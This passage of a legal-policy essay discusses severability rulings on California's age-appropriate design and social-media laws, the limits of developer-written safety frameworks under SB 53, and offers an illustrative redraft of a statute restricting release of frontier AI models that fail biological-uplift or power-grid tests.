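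Businesses had lost the cure period, a protection that nobody had challenged, and NetChoice then argued that the rest of the Act could not survive without it. The trial judge agreed. She noted that the bill had no cure period on 1 August 2022, that legislators added a 45-day period on 11 August and extended it to 90 days on 22 August, and that the bill passed only after that. She concluded that the legislature might not have passed the Act without it.

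In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated that part of her order. The August amendments had also changed the rules on age estimation and dark patterns and exempted broadband services and physical products, so their timing did not prove that the bill passed because of the cure period. The panel could not tell whether the rest of the Act could stand without the cure period, and sent the question back to the district court. More than three years after NetChoice sued, the 90-day cure period could still invalidate the whole Act. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling On California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* adds that the state had earlier agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement, and that the Act may remain unenforceable for some time.

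California courts will remove an invalid provision and keep the rest if the remaining text still reads properly, if it can work without the missing part, and if the legislature would have preferred it to nothing. Drafters can prepare for these tests by giving the catch-all its own subsection and making sure no duty elsewhere refers to it. The definition of catastrophic harm should be outside that subsection, so that the remaining provisions don't become vague if a court removes the catch-all. Any warning or cure period that applies only to unlisted harms should be inside the subsection, so that a court can't remove the warning and leave the fine.

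In 2025, the Ninth Circuit reviewed a better-organized statute, California's SB 976 on addictive social media feeds. It blocked only a rule that would have limited children's view of "like" counts by default. According to the industry-backed blog Project DISCO, the court could remove this rule cleanly because the Act listed it separately and contained a severability clause, which the children's code lacked.

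Drafting offices disagree about whether to include a severability clause. The Alabama manual recommends one only if part of the bill may be invalid and the legislature's intention to save the rest isn't clear. The Pennsylvania Code's *Severability clause* tells drafters not to use one, because a general statute already makes every Pennsylvania law severable. The Texas Government Code's *Severability of Statutes* (1985) also saves a statute's valid applications, so a court could bar the state from using a provision against one company and leave it in force for others.

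A severability clause is easy to add, but it doesn't guarantee that a court will keep the rest of a law after striking down one part. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* says only that such a clause "may persuade a court" to do so, and California's highest court treats neither its presence nor its absence as conclusive. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank, advises agencies to explain specifically in the analysis behind a rule why its parts can stand alone. Legislators could do the same in a finding, such as "The Legislature would have enacted this section without the subsection on unlisted harms." They should write that only if it's true, because a court that believes them will leave the narrower law in force.

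### The developer's own promises

A legislature can avoid much of this work by penalizing a company that breaks its own published framework, as SB 53 does. But the company can write its framework to suit itself. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for it.

If a framework promises "appropriate measures where risks are significant", a state could hardly ever prove a breach, so the vague wording protects the developer instead of exposing it to unexpected liability. The drafter can require precision without choosing the level of safety: "For each listed cause, the framework must state which test the developer will run, what result will make it act, and what it will then do." A company could still lawfully promise to act only when 90 of 100 novices succeed, but customers, journalists and legislators could see how lax that was. If the statute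 also required the threshold to be "adequate", the law would again contain a vague word, although a court would at least have a written number to judge.

A company could also weaken its promise shortly before releasing a model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so publication may come after the release. A drafter could require that any change weakening a commitment take effect only 60 days after it is published. That would also delay honest corrections, such as replacing a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

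References to "industry best practices" need care in both kinds of law. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match best practice. Neither provision penalizes a company for departing from an unwritten practice, but a law that ordered developers to "follow industry best practices" would. If one company tests with novices, another with trained biologists and a third with neither, neither a developer nor a court can tell which practice is best. In *TCP Specialists*, by contrast, the government had an expert who could point to a distance of 100 feet.

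Drafters can name a particular standard and edition. That edition will go out of date, but automatically adopting every later one would let a private standards body rewrite the law.

### The clause redrafted

The original clause was short:

> No developer may release a frontier model that poses a serious risk of enabling a biological attack, a serious risk of disabling a power grid, or any other serious risk of catastrophic harm.

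A narrower version, with the same maximum fine of $10 million, might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations, and a legislature would need experts to choose them.

> (1) "Catastrophic harm" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.
>
> (2) "Dangerous result" means either of the following:
>
> (a) At least 30 of 100 novices complete the laboratory steps in Schedule A with the model's help, and at least twice as many complete them with its help as without it.
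>
> (b) The model, without human help, cuts off the power in the simulated grid in Schedule B in at least 5 of 100 attempts.
>
> (3) Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall run both tests on the version it plans to release. A developer may not release a version that it knows has produced a dangerous result.
>
> (4) A developer that learns that a customer is using its model to plan a biological attack or to disable a power grid shall end that customer's access within 24 hours.
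>
> (5) A developer whose testing shows that a model could help cause catastrophic harm in any other way shall send the results to the office within 15 days. The office may order the developer in writing to take a specific measure that reduces the danger. The developer owes a penalty under this subsection only if it fails to report or does not comply with an order within 30 days.
>
> (6) A developer does not violate this section by following a written opinion from the office.
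>
> (7) The office may add a dangerous result by rule, after public comment, if it finds that a model producing that result could help cause catastrophic harm. The rule applies only to models released more than 90 days after the office publishes the rule.
>
> (8) The subsections of this section are severable.

Under subsection (3), the developer tests the model with its safeguards on if users will get it that way. A company that passes the test after adding a filter can release the model, and nobody has to decide whether the filter was reasonable. A company that publishes a model for download can't rely on a filter that runs only on its own computers. The railway company could release its model without reporting anything, because the damage its testers feared was only half the $1 billion threshold.

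A challenger would probably attack subsection (5) first, because "could help cause" is loose. A developer worried about those words can send in its results. If a court struck the subsection down anyway, the rest would still make sense, and the two tests would remain in force.

The redraft would miss some serious dangers. Suppose a model barely helps novices, who can't handle the equipment, but helps a trained virologist make an existing virus much more contagious. The model would pass the test in Schedule A. If the developer never tested it with virologists, the developer would have no results to report under subsection (5) and could lawfully release a model that might contribute to thousands of deaths. The original clause would probably have covered that release. The office could add a test with experts once someone noticed the danger, but the new test would apply only to later models.
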